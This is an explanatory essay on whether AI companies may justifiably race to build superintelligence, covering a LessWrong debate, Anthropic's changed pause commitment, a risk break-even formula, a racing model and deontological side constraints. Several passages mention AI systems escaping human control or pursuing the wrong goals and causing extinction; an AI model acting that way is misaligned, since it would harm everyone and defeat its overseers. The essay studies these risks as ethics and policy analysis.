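# Moral prohibitions and risk-reduction arguments in the race to build extinction-level technology

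## What the dispute is about

Extinction-level technology is technology whose development or use carries a real chance of killing all or nearly all humans. Nuclear weapons are an older candidate, but in the current debate the term mainly means superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than any human at almost every kind of intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it. Many of their leaders and researchers think it may kill everyone, and some of them treat this as a reason to take part, because a careless company may get there first if a careful one stays out. Their critics could agree with them on every probability and still disagree about what to do, because they think building such a thing is wrong in roughly the way murder is wrong, and that being more careful than the next builder does not excuse it.

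Ben Pace and Neel Nanda had this argument in 2025 on LessWrong, a web forum whose members have long worried about AI. Pace helps run the forum, and Nanda was a researcher at Google DeepMind, one of the companies in question. The argument began with a post about the AI company Anthropic in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*. Samin wrote that ordinary professional ethics requires engineers to stop shipping a technology when their own colleagues, including the chief executive, think it has a double-digit percentage chance of causing human extinction.

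Pace agreed, and stated the point as a prohibition. "Building an extinction-machine is wrong," Pace wrote, even if the builder is slightly more likely than the others to pull back in time. Pace compared the rule to the one against murder, and thought it was the line that people looking back on a ruined civilization would most naturally draw. Nanda replied that they disagreed about morality. If an action made extinction less likely, Nanda was "very strongly in favour of people taking it", and thought that the higher the stakes, the more the decision should depend on its consequences.

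Nanda later gave a more guarded version in Samin's thread, arguing that it can be permissible to act even if your act raises the danger in some way. This applies if there is a realistic chance that the catastrophe happens anyway, and you believe you can make it less likely overall, even after allowing for your own biases and overconfidence. Nanda was defending a kind of plan and did not claim that Anthropic was carrying it out well.

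### Consequences and constraints

The dispute involves two ways of thinking that moral philosophers call consequentialism and deontology. Consequentialism is the view that acts or rules are right or wrong depending on how good their results are. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong in themselves, even when doing them would have better results.

Suppose Maria's brother is about to tell their parents two lies, and Maria can stop him only by lying herself. A consequentialist who counts lies as bad results should, all else equal, want Maria to lie, because one lie is fewer than two. A deontologist who thinks lying is wrong will want her to keep quiet, because she is responsible for her own lies and not for her brother's. On this view, Maria is bound by a constraint, which is a moral rule against a kind of act that applies even when breaking it would prevent more acts of that kind.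 Forum writers usually call this a "deontological bar" or "line". A constraint need not be absolute. Many people who would tell Maria to keep quiet here would let her lie to save a life.

Nanda can fairly be called a consequentialist, but Pace is only partly a deontologist, because Pace also thinks that we should ultimately judge things by their consequences. Pace defends firm lines on the grounds that people are bad at working out consequences. A lie may look harmless and still help to tip a society into a state where everyone lies, and nobody can foresee this by looking at the single case. On this account, people who treat certain acts as off limits will, over time, do better than people who calculate afresh on each occasion. This view is close to rule consequentialism, which holds that an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results.

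Nanda replied that this only moves the disagreement to the choice of rules. Pace thinks one set of rules has better consequences, other people think another does, and anyone who proposes a rule still has to argue for it. Pace thought this missed the point. If we adopt a rule because we can't trust our calculations, we shouldn't redo them every time the rule becomes inconvenient.

Part of the dispute is about how to decide, and that affects what could settle it. Imagine that a company knew, with no room for self-deception, that its taking part would cut the chance of extinction from 20% to 18%. Nanda would want it to take part. A traditional deontologist could still object, because the company would be risking the lives of people who never agreed to it. Pace's position is less clear, because Pace's reason for the rule is that we never have such certain knowledge, and the example stipulates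 that the company does. Pace might well reply that a company that believes it has such knowledge is the kind to worry about. That would be a claim about how far people can trust their own reasoning, and historical evidence could bear on it.

### The race, and what the people in it say

In this debate, a race means that several developers are building the same dangerous technology, and each hurries for fear that another will finish first. The best-known competitors are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Smaller ones include Thinking Machines and Inherent Laboratories, which SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) mentions among the employers of people who signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" that July. Governments have also joined, since the United States does not want to lose to China.

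Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the letter's signatories, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary. The usual explanation for why they don't just slow down themselves is that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios uses in its headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better for itself by pressing on, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had stopped.

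In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

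Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also given a figure, but for a vaguer outcome. At a public event in September 2025, an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", slang for one's probability of an AI catastrophe. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". A syndicated article that NDTV carried a year later gives the range as 10 to 25%. Things could go really badly without everyone dying, so his figure is not directly comparable to Hubinger's.

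People outside Anthropic express similar views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whom many call the godfather of AI, puts the chance of human extinction at 10 to 20%, and Elon Musk puts it at up to 20%. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, gave no number, but he expects that if developers build superintelligence without much more robust alignment, humans will lose control of it for good, and then most people could die.

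These numbers deserve little weight as measurements. There are no past superintelligences to count, and Axios suggests that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The numbers matter to the ethical dispute because they show what the builders believe about their own work, and a company that sincerely thought its product harmless would need no special argument for making it.

### The argument in four steps

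Why, then, do they go on? Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, gave a short answer after Coxon's resignation. Marks put it down to a mixture of commercial incentives and the belief that developers are racing against less responsible rivals, who would abuse the technology or build it less safely. Commercial incentives may explain why a company builds, but they hardly justify risking everyone's life. The belief about rivals is meant to justify it, and we can set it out as an argument:

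1. The technology may kill everyone.
2. Others will build it anyway.
3. Our taking part lowers the risk.
4. So we may take part.

This is the risk-reduction argument, which is for people who would rather nobody took the risk. NDTV's article also describes people who defend the work because they think its benefits, such as an end to disease and poverty, are worth the danger. They don't need the second and third steps, because if the benefits justify the danger, they do so whether or not anyone else is building the technology.

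Some critics reject the first step, that the technology could kill everyone. A Bloomberg Opinion column reprinted in Mint quotes Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit. Masad doubts that self-improving AI will produce a sudden leap in intelligence, because bottlenecks will take years to clear. The column also cites the computer scientist Andrew Ng's old remark that fearing such things is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Masad's point is mostly about speed, and slower progress could still lead to superintelligence. But anyone who does reject the first step is not taking a side in this dispute, because Pace's prohibition and Nanda's risk-reduction argument both depend on it.

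The second step, that others will build the technology anyway, seems realistic, and people in the industry often take it for granted. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", in an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed. When somebody in Samin's thread said that human-level AI was coming whether Samin liked it or not, the reply was "Nope", on the grounds that the companies could not go on if the public knew what the forum's readers know. Another participant guessed that if OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all stopped, the rest of the field would need five to ten more years to get there. If that guess is right, others would still build the technology, but much later, and nearly everyone in the debate says they want more time to work on safety. The premise is also peculiar because each company can make it true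 for the others. Anthropic goes on because OpenAI will, and OpenAI can say the same about Anthropic.

The third step is about a counterfactual (what would happen if the agent did not act), which is easy to get wrong. One participant in the thread imagined an employee who puts the chance of doom at 15% if Anthropic builds human-level AI and 30% if some other company does. As a reply pointed out, on these estimates Anthropic's participation halves the risk only if Anthropic gets there first and the other companies then don't build their own. The right comparison is between a world with Anthropic in the race and one without it, and Anthropic's presence may well make the other companies move faster. Samin thinks that helping to keep Anthropic at the frontier does harm on balance.

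The Mint column makes a related complaint. Amodei has spoken of making Anthropic the leading company so that it can pull the rest of the industry along, but the columnist writes that he has not explained how racing harder keeps anyone safe. The columnist also calls the whole argument circular and unfalsifiable, which seems too strong, since its second and third steps are claims about the world and could turn out false. The columnist's worry that nothing in this reasoning would ever make a company stop is more justified. As long as one less careful rival remains, the argument supports continuing just as well at a 60% risk of extinction as at 10%.

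Pace makes a different kind of objection, which is that one could accept Nanda's first three steps and still reject the fourth. Getting from "this lowers the risk" to "we may do this" requires a further premise, roughly that an act that lowers the overall risk is permissible even when the act is helping to build the dangerous technology. A consequentialist would find this premise nearly obvious, and even too weak, because if taking part lowers the risk of extinction, a company that can take part probably ought to. But for someone who believes in a constraint against building such technology, this premise is exactly what is in dispute, and better forecasts will not establish it.

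### The company, the employee and the critic

The "we" in the fourth step is a company, but people on both sides go on to draw conclusions about individuals. There are three separate questions here: whether a company may build the technology, whether a person may work at a company that does, and whether outsiders should condemn either.

The company and its employees can be judged differently. Samin thinks Anthropic should not be in the race, but still credits some people there with very useful safety work. Coxon and Marks describe the danger in much the same way, but Coxon, who trained models, left. Marks, who does safety research and wants the industry to slow down, stays in the hope of making extinction less likely. Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) explains why he made the opposite move to Coxon's, leaving a grant-making foundation to help design the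 character of Anthropic's AI, Claude. A single employee changes much less than a company does and can often choose which part of the work to help with, so the employee's choice may be defensible even if the company's is not.

Condemning people raises separate difficulties, because blame has effects of its own and people can do wrong without deserving much of it. *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working* in the AI industry calls on critics to go beyond technical warnings and label people evil when they do evil things. One reader, citing the Talmud, was willing to stigmatize a group as such but not its individual members. *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a response to Scott Alexander's essay *What Deontological Bars?*, argues that moral prohibitions should take into account what the actor believes. An engineer who has never taken the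 danger seriously is not knowingly helping to build a machine that may kill everyone. Hubinger, who puts the chance above 10%, does not have that defense and would need the risk-reduction argument or something like it.

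## The argument that a careful developer lowers the risk by taking part

Joe Carlsmith defends his move to Anthropic even though he thinks that the technology has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's entire future and that Anthropic may well play an important part in the disaster. He also thinks that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He spent much of a year working out the best plan he knows, which amounts to getting lucky or getting weaker AIs to solve the problem in time.

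Carlsmith nevertheless considers Anthropic "net positive in expectation", meaning that he expects its good effects to outweigh its bad ones. The bad effects are that it intensifies the race, brings dangerous systems closer and does some of the risky development itself. The good effects come from work that a frontier company (one whose models are among the most capable) is well placed to do, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do. It can show others how to test models for danger, publish credible evidence of any danger it finds, and support regulation. He feels worse about the industry when he pictures it without Anthropic. He is less sure of this than he would like to be, and he does not think his own decision to work there depends on it.

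Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway. He does not claim that its benefits currently justify the danger, and he would much prefer a world in which nobody could build it. But he does not conclude that Anthropic should shut down alone. He does think a time may come when it should drop out, perhaps to campaign and to publish alignment research, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. A reader asked him what conditions would call for dropping out.

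Some people think the benefits are enough. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone now alive will die of something. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would hold their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then raises life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%. The calculation counts only people who already exist, and Bostrom says that it does not by itself imply any policy. When he allows for safety improving over time, the best choice is often to wait, typically for less than ten years. The Swedish mathematician Olle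 Häggström still reads the paper as a case for rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in *Full speed ahead*. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks warns that utilitarians at AI companies, who want as much wellbeing as possible no matter whose it is, might risk human extinction for a cosmos full of blissful AIs. Readers who discussed the article under the heading *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* replied that a utilitarian can want humans to survive, and that an AI with the wrong goals would not aim at anyone's wellbeing.

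### How taking part is supposed to help

Anthropic's own argument is closer to Carlsmith's. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic's AI should behave, calls the company's strategy "a calculated bet". The company believes that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier rather than leave it to others.

The bet could succeed most directly if Anthropic built human-level AI first. One participant in the LessWrong thread explained the hope that the first company to do so would have a large say in what people first use the technology for, and in the rules and expectations that grow up around it, though few people expect that company to keep a monopoly. The columnist in Mint asks why anyone would be safer if an intelligence explosion (a rapid run of AI systems building better AI systems) started at Anthropic. Either Anthropic's system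 would have to be less likely to go wrong, or Anthropic would have to use it to keep other people's systems from going wrong. The first is hard to rely on while the company, as Hubinger admits, has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

Safety research may require working near the frontier, though it does not require being first. Some dangerous behavior may appear only in the most capable models, and a company that has trained such a model can study it before anyone else can. Carlsmith adds that even a successful slowdown mostly provides time, which somebody has to use to learn how to make these systems safe. This seems right, but it supports having access to frontier models more than building them. Outside researchers could do much of the same work if the companies gave them access.

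Anthropic also hopes that other companies will copy it. Amodei calls this a "race to the top," in which Anthropic raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that a company can build the technology responsibly. He defended the idea in an October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic who investigates AI companies, arguing that the forces behind a race to the top are far more effective if the company exerting them is at the frontier. The blog thezvi carries the reply in full.

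There is some evidence that a careful developer influences its rivals. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, and within a few months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones. Even a critical post, thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives Anthropic credit for that. Some companies have also added filters, much as Anthropic did, to stop their models from helping with biological weapons. But Amodei mentions that Anthropic's filters are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes win customers by advertising looser ones. In that part of the market, a careful company's example seems to have given its rivals a reason to promote weaker safeguards.

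The last of the usual channels is law, where a company can use its influence to strengthen or weaken regulation. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act all call for frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and Anthropic (2026) says that voluntary policies like its own helped inform them. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. Calvin points out that Anthropic also gave Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law. He thinks the bill would make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. According to thezvi's summary, Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better.

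Amodei's broader answer to Calvin is that Anthropic has made safety decisions that cost it a great deal. It had a new, more powerful class of models, Mythos, in February 2026 but kept them from general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use for hacking. It also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control. These sacrifices are good evidence that Anthropic is sincere about safety, but weaker evidence that its taking part lowers the risk, because a company can give up a lot of money for safety and still make everyone else hurry. If a company's good example influences others, its bad example can too. According to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*, Anthropic declined to submit its Mythos 5.1 model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release.

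### The promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic used the risk-reduction argument to withdraw a promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework published in 2023, required the company to have stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the required safeguards were those needed to keep risk at an acceptable level. The promise covered Anthropic's own models and applied regardless of what other developers did.

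Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no such promise. Much like Nanda, the company reasons that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. It argues that if one developer paused while the rest went on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Fortune (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company felt that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone while its competitors pressed ahead.

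Anthropic gave other reasons when it announced the change. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would be a clear signal that persuaded other companies and governments to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were released before the trials finished. Governments moved slowly. Some of the safeguards for later models also looked impossible for one company to achieve. One was security against the most capable state hackers, which a report by the RAND research institute describes as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the later requirements loosely enough to meet them easily, but preferred to admit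 the problem and rewrite the policy.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. The policy makes no commitment for the case the risk-reduction argument is about, where a careless rival is close behind. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, but it had that freedom before it made any commitments.

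If pausing alone would change nobody else's behavior, a consequentialist would understandably not want to commit to it. But by dropping its commitment, Anthropic gave up a way of influencing that behavior, because rivals and governments can plan around a promise but not around a company's future judgment. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" and that it was preparing for one that looked likely, so it gave up the commitment before finding out whether keeping it would have influenced anyone.

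### The break-even point

We can put the first of these channels, that of being first, into a simple formula. Let *x* be the chance that the careful developer is first if it enters the race. Let *c* be the risk of catastrophe if it is first, and *o* the risk if another developer is first. Entering may also make the others hurry, so let *d* be the risk that this haste adds to their work. If the careful developer stays out, the total risk is just *o*. If it enters, the total risk is

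*xc* + (1 − *x*)(*o* + *d*).

A little rearranging shows that entry lowers the risk when

*x*(*o* − *c*) > (1 − *x*)*d*.

A careful developer lowers the overall risk by taking part if the risk it removes by sometimes winning in place of a careless developer is greater than the risk it adds by speeding up the race when someone else wins anyway.

The imagined employee in the LessWrong thread put *c* at 15% and *o* at 30%. If *x* is 25%, as it might be for one of four evenly matched companies, and entry adds no haste, then entry lowers the total risk from 30% to about 26%. That is a real improvement, but well short of halving the risk. The improvement disappears once *d* reaches 5 percentage points. If Anthropic's presence raised the risk of its rivals' work from 30% to 36%, the total risk would be higher than without Anthropic, even though the risk from its own work was only 15%.

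A company is most likely to err in its own favor when it estimates *c*. If the careful developer's risk is really 25%, entry helps only when *d* is below about 1.7 points. The table gives the largest *d* at which entry breaks even, with *o* held at 30%.

| Chance of being first (*x*) | *c* = 15% | *c* = 20% | *c* = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 points | 1.1 points | 0.6 points |
| 25% | 5 points | 3.3 points | 1.7 points |
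| 50% | 15 points | 10 points | 5 points |

A developer that is unlikely to be first has very little room for error. This is one reason someone who accepts the argument will want the company to stay at the front, and Calvin's list of complaints includes a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". But a company usually improves its chance of being first by working faster, which gives the others a reason to work faster too, so the effort that raises *x* is likely to raise *d* as well.

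Nobody has measured *d*, and it is hard to see how anyone could, but some cases are suggestive. One participant in the thread pointed to o1, the model with which OpenAI showed in 2024 that training an AI to reason at length before answering makes it much more capable. Many groups had been tinkering with the idea, but it took OpenAI's success for everyone to pour resources into it. A success at Anthropic could presumably have the same effect.

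### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only the first system, but the other companies may go on to build theirs. Suppose Anthropic builds the first system at a 15% risk and, if nothing goes wrong, a rival then builds its own at the usual 30% risk. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 40%, higher than the 30% if only the rival had built one. Being first helps only if it changes what happens next, for instance if the first system helps defend against later ones or governments step in.

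Research, norms and law are also missing, and if they have any effect, it is in Anthropic's favor, because they could make a rival's system safer even when the rival wins. We can include them by letting *d* stand for the total effect of Anthropic's presence on its rivals' risk. If the good effects are larger than the bad, *d* is negative, and entry lowers the risk no matter how small Anthropic's chance of being first, provided that its own work is no more dangerous than its rivals'. This is roughly what Carlsmith believes. His case requires Anthropic's example and research to do more good than its competition does harm, even if Anthropic doesn't win.

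The formula also omits the effect that a company already in the race might have by leaving. Nanda doubted that the other companies would change course if Anthropic stopped trying to build human-level AI. Pace thought they might. Pace argued that if a company closed a business worth billions because it feared causing extinction, the public would take the danger more seriously, and so would employees at the other companies and their friends. No AI company of this size has tried it, so both are guessing, but the effect would not have to be very large to justify leaving. With the thread's figures and a *d* of 2 points, Anthropic's taking part lowers the total risk by 2.25 points. If its public departure would lower its rivals' risk by more than that, it should leave on consequentialist grounds.

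The participant in the thread who guessed that a halt by the three leading companies would gain five to ten years also thought that getting any one of them to stop would be a significant step toward stopping all three. A company that uses the formula to ask what will happen if it alone stops is treating the other companies' decisions as fixed, but its halt might influence them.

Each developer can also believe that it is the careful one. Suppose two companies each believe that their own risk is 15% and the other's is 30%. Each will conclude that it ought to take part. They cannot both be right, and if both in fact run a risk of 30%, neither lowers the risk by being first, so there is no benefit to offset the haste that its participation causes. Anthropic wrote in *When AI Builds Itself*, in June 2026, that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let "the least cautious actors" catch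 up. A reader on LessWrong asked which less cautious actors it meant. An outsider has no special reason to accept a company's ranking of itself, and the more companies make this judgment separately, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong.

### What an extra competitor does to a race

So far, *c* and *d* have been assumed values. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model of how they might arise from competition between several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, set at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety, wins the race. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster.

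Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that suits it best, given what the others choose. The solution is the point at which no team would gain by changing its level (a Nash equilibrium).

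In the simplest version, no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If there are *n* teams, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ/(*en*),

or zero if μ is at least *en*. With both μ and *e* at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five. The reason is that a team that cuts its safety a little improves its chance of beating the others, and pays for this with a higher chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. When there are more teams, each would have won less often, so cutting safety costs it less. Enmity matters just as much as numbers in this version, and halving it in the race between three teams brings the chance of disaster down from 67% to 33%.

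More surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know neither their own skill nor anyone else's. Each extra team still adds to the danger when everyone's skill is public. But extra teams can lower the danger when teams know only their own skill and skill counts for much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With μ at 4 and enmity at one half, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 4.7% to 4%.

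The model gives some reason to expect that a new competitor makes a race more dangerous, but it does not show that Anthropic has done so. Anthropic's defenders rely on factors that the model leaves out. Its teams all want the same kinds of thing, and none is more conscientious than the others. It also excludes research that one team shares with the rest, and a government that might intervene.

However, the scoring rule makes a careful developer less likely to win. If two teams compete with μ at 1 and one insists on a safety level a quarter of a point higher than the other's, the safer team's chance of winning falls from 50% to about 28%. In the break-even formula, a developer that keeps *c* low will therefore tend to have a low *x* as well, unless it is more skilled than its rivals. Amodei described a trade of this kind in his reply to Calvin. He wrote that Anthropic had probably given up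 a significant part of a lead of several months by holding back the Mythos models until the safeguards were ready.

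## The murder analogy

Even if a company got all of these numbers right and its taking part would lower the risk of extinction, Pace would still want it to stop. Pace thinks building a machine that may kill everyone is unacceptable even when it prevents a more dangerous machine, just as murder is unacceptable even when it prevents other murders.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick called rules of this kind side constraints in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* illustrates the idea with a case in which someone can stop a killer from murdering three people only by killing a fourth, who has done nothing wrong. Nozick thinks they must not do it. The rule against killing limits what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of having fewer killings.

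Someone can accept the first three steps of the risk-reduction argument and still reject the fourth, because a side constraint against building the technology forbids each developer to build it, even to reduce the total danger.

Nozick's reason for believing in side constraints matters for AI. A person may reasonably accept some pain at the dentist's to avoid worse pain later, because the same person suffers and benefits. Utilitarians reason about society in much the same way. Nozick objects that society is not a big person who loses one life and gains three. Killing B to save the others "uses him and benefits the others. Nothing more."

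In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Philippa Foot (1967) discusses a more practical reason for such rules, which is that without them we would be at the mercy of bad people. A mad murderer who always keeps his promises could give us a duty to kill an innocent person by threatening to kill two others if we refuse. Foot thinks we may refuse, because our duty not to injure people is stricter than our duty to stop others from injuring them. An AI company without such a rule is in a similar position, since a sufficiently reckless rival can give it a duty to build.

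### Why forbid an act that prevents more of the same?

In *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, Samuel Scheffler (1985) finds this puzzling and asks, "How can the minimization of morally objectionable conduct be morally unacceptable?" We normally think that, other things being equal, it is rational to choose the option that is certain to better achieve a worthwhile goal. Deontologists think murder is bad, yet they sometimes require us to act in a way that leads to more murders.

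The obvious reply is that deontologists give each person the goal of not committing murder, not the goal of reducing the number of murders. Scheffler thinks this kind of reply would work for egoists, who hold that you should look after yourself and don't mind if fewer people overall do well as a result. But deontologists think it would be better, from a point of view wider than any one person's, if nobody committed murder, and this is part of their explanation of why you shouldn't commit one even when it would benefit you. So they can hardly be indifferent to whether there is one murder or three.

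In the 1980s, Foot tried to resolve the puzzle differently. She argued that calling the result of an unjust act a "better state of affairs" has no clear sense outside consequentialist theories. Scheffler replied that we can state the puzzle without that phrase, by counting the murders.

*The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* (Christa Johnson, 2019) raises a further problem for the goal of keeping one's own hands clean. If my goal is only to avoid killing anyone myself, it gives me no guidance when killing one person now would prevent me from killing five later. An AI company could face a similar choice if it had already released a dangerous system and could make that system safe only by building another dangerous one. The company would then be breaking the rule to limit the harm from its own earlier breach, so it would not help to point out that it isn't responsible for its rivals.

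The best reply to Scheffler comes from the philosopher Frances Kamm, who argues that what others may do to you is part of your moral standing, whatever actually happens to you. If A may kill B to save X, Y and Z, then others may kill any of us when the numbers favor it. If A may not, then all of us are inviolable in this respect, including X, Y and Z. Even if W murders them, it remains impermissible to murder them, so they keep their standing. On this account, the constraint both condemns a type of bad event and reflects how much each person matters, and A cannot show greater respect for how much people matter by killing B.

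Shelly Kagan objected that there is more than one kind of standing. If A had to save X, Y and Z even if B had to die, we would all be less inviolable but more worth saving, and it isn't obvious that this would be a lower status. Scheffler allowed that constraints might be defensible, either by identifying an important fact about people that only constraints respect, or by showing that there is more to rationality than maximizing. Kamm's reply is a good attempt at the first kind of defense. It makes believing in constraints reasonable, though it probably won't persuade anyone who lacks the intuition about B.

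### Four cases from the thread

In Samin's thread, Pace asked Nanda to imagine an assassin who is going to kill two people, and who offers to spare one if you kill the other. Pace thought you should still be prosecuted for murder if you accept. Nanda agreed that murder is wrong, but thought this was because nearly everyone accepts the rule against it, we all benefit from that agreement, and each murder weakens it. Nanda thought the AI race was different, because the other companies would carry on if Anthropic stopped. Pace replied that we can't wait for society to agree before we have any moral rules, since it was wrong to go along with Nazism even though the government endorsed it.

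Nozick's B would have been safe if A had done nothing, but Pace's assassin, on the most natural reading, was already going to kill both people, so the one you kill would have died anyway. Nanda's main objection to the murder analogy was that a murder victim would otherwise have lived, whereas if a company stays out of the race, someone else may build the system and everyone may die regardless. If Pace is right about the assassin, the fact that a victim would have died anyway is not enough to excuse a killing.

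Pace made the point again with an analogy in which several people are planning to murder Bob. The argument is that you may not murder Bob yourself, even by a method that is slightly less likely to work. That is hard to deny, but the analogy doesn't specify what the other plotters will do next. If they also attack him, your attempt has only added to the danger, as a careful company's system does when a rival then builds another. If they will instead go home once anybody has attacked him, your attack may lower his risk, and your reasons start to matter. If you want Bob dead but are a poor shot, you are attempting murder. If you shoot him with a tranquilizer dart so that the plotters think he is dead, knowing that the drug has a 15% chance of killing him, you are trying to save his life. Anthropic's description of its own work resembles only the second case, and few people would call the person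 with the dart a murderer.

Nanda thought the word "murder" was obscuring things and suggested talking about actions that may lead to death. He gave the example of a surgeon, who may perform a dangerous operation on a patient with a deadly illness. Pace replied that the surgeon needs the patient's consent, and that if the patient died after an operation without it, the family could sue. Pace also thought Nanda's wording was far too broad. Nanda had suggested that LessWrong may itself have sped up AI by drawing attention to it, so his wording would cover both running a web forum and committing murder. Pace thought "don't build a doomsday machine" was a simple and natural rule, and that nobody would draw a similar line against forums.

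Pace is right about consent. Doctors do operate without it on unconscious patients in emergencies, when they can't ask and the patient would presumably agree. AI companies would struggle to claim this exception, because they can ask the public.

The patient in Nanda's example is also ill, whereas the main danger in the race comes from other developers. A closer analogy would be a healthy patient and five surgeons, all preparing to perform a dangerous operation that the patient never requested. The most careful surgeon rushes to operate first because the other four are worse. This may well improve the patient's chance of surviving. But the patient would prefer that none of them operate, and the careful surgeon's rush gives the others a reason to rush.

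Pace's last comparison was with a country where two political factions both have supporters who want to commit genocide against their neighbors. Pace denied that this makes it acceptable to found a third faction that is just as eager for genocide but has wiser leaders. Nanda had no objection to founding one, because it might make genocide less likely in many ways. For instance, it might draw support away from the other two, or its leaders might win and then refuse to commit the genocide their supporters want.

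Nanda seems right that founding the party could be permissible, but founding a party isn't genocide. The case is harder if the leaders win and decide to carry out a genocide themselves because they expect to kill fewer people than their rivals would. Most people would say this is forbidden and that the rivals' plans don't excuse it. An AI company reaches the corresponding point when it builds a system it thinks may kill everyone. A company that worked near the frontier but was determined to stop before then would be like party leaders who intend to refuse to carry out a genocide. Anthropic has not promised to stop if a careless rival is close behind.

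### Victims who would die anyway

Bernard Williams's best-known example, from 1973, is a larger version of Pace's assassin. Jim, on a botanical expedition in South America, comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one himself; otherwise the soldiers will shoot all twenty. The captives beg him to accept. Williams thought that Jim probably should shoot, but he denied that this was as obvious as utilitarians make it seem. It matters that Jim would be the one doing the killing, and a utilitarian has trouble explaining why.

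Deontologists disagree about such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains that some of them understand the constraint as a rule against causing death, and hold that merely hastening a death that was about to happen doesn't count as causing it in the relevant sense. On this view, a rescuer may cut the rope if a falling climber is dragging him down, and Jim could be allowed to shoot. Others understand the constraint as a rule against using people, and they would forbid Jim to shoot because he would be using one captive's death to free the rest.

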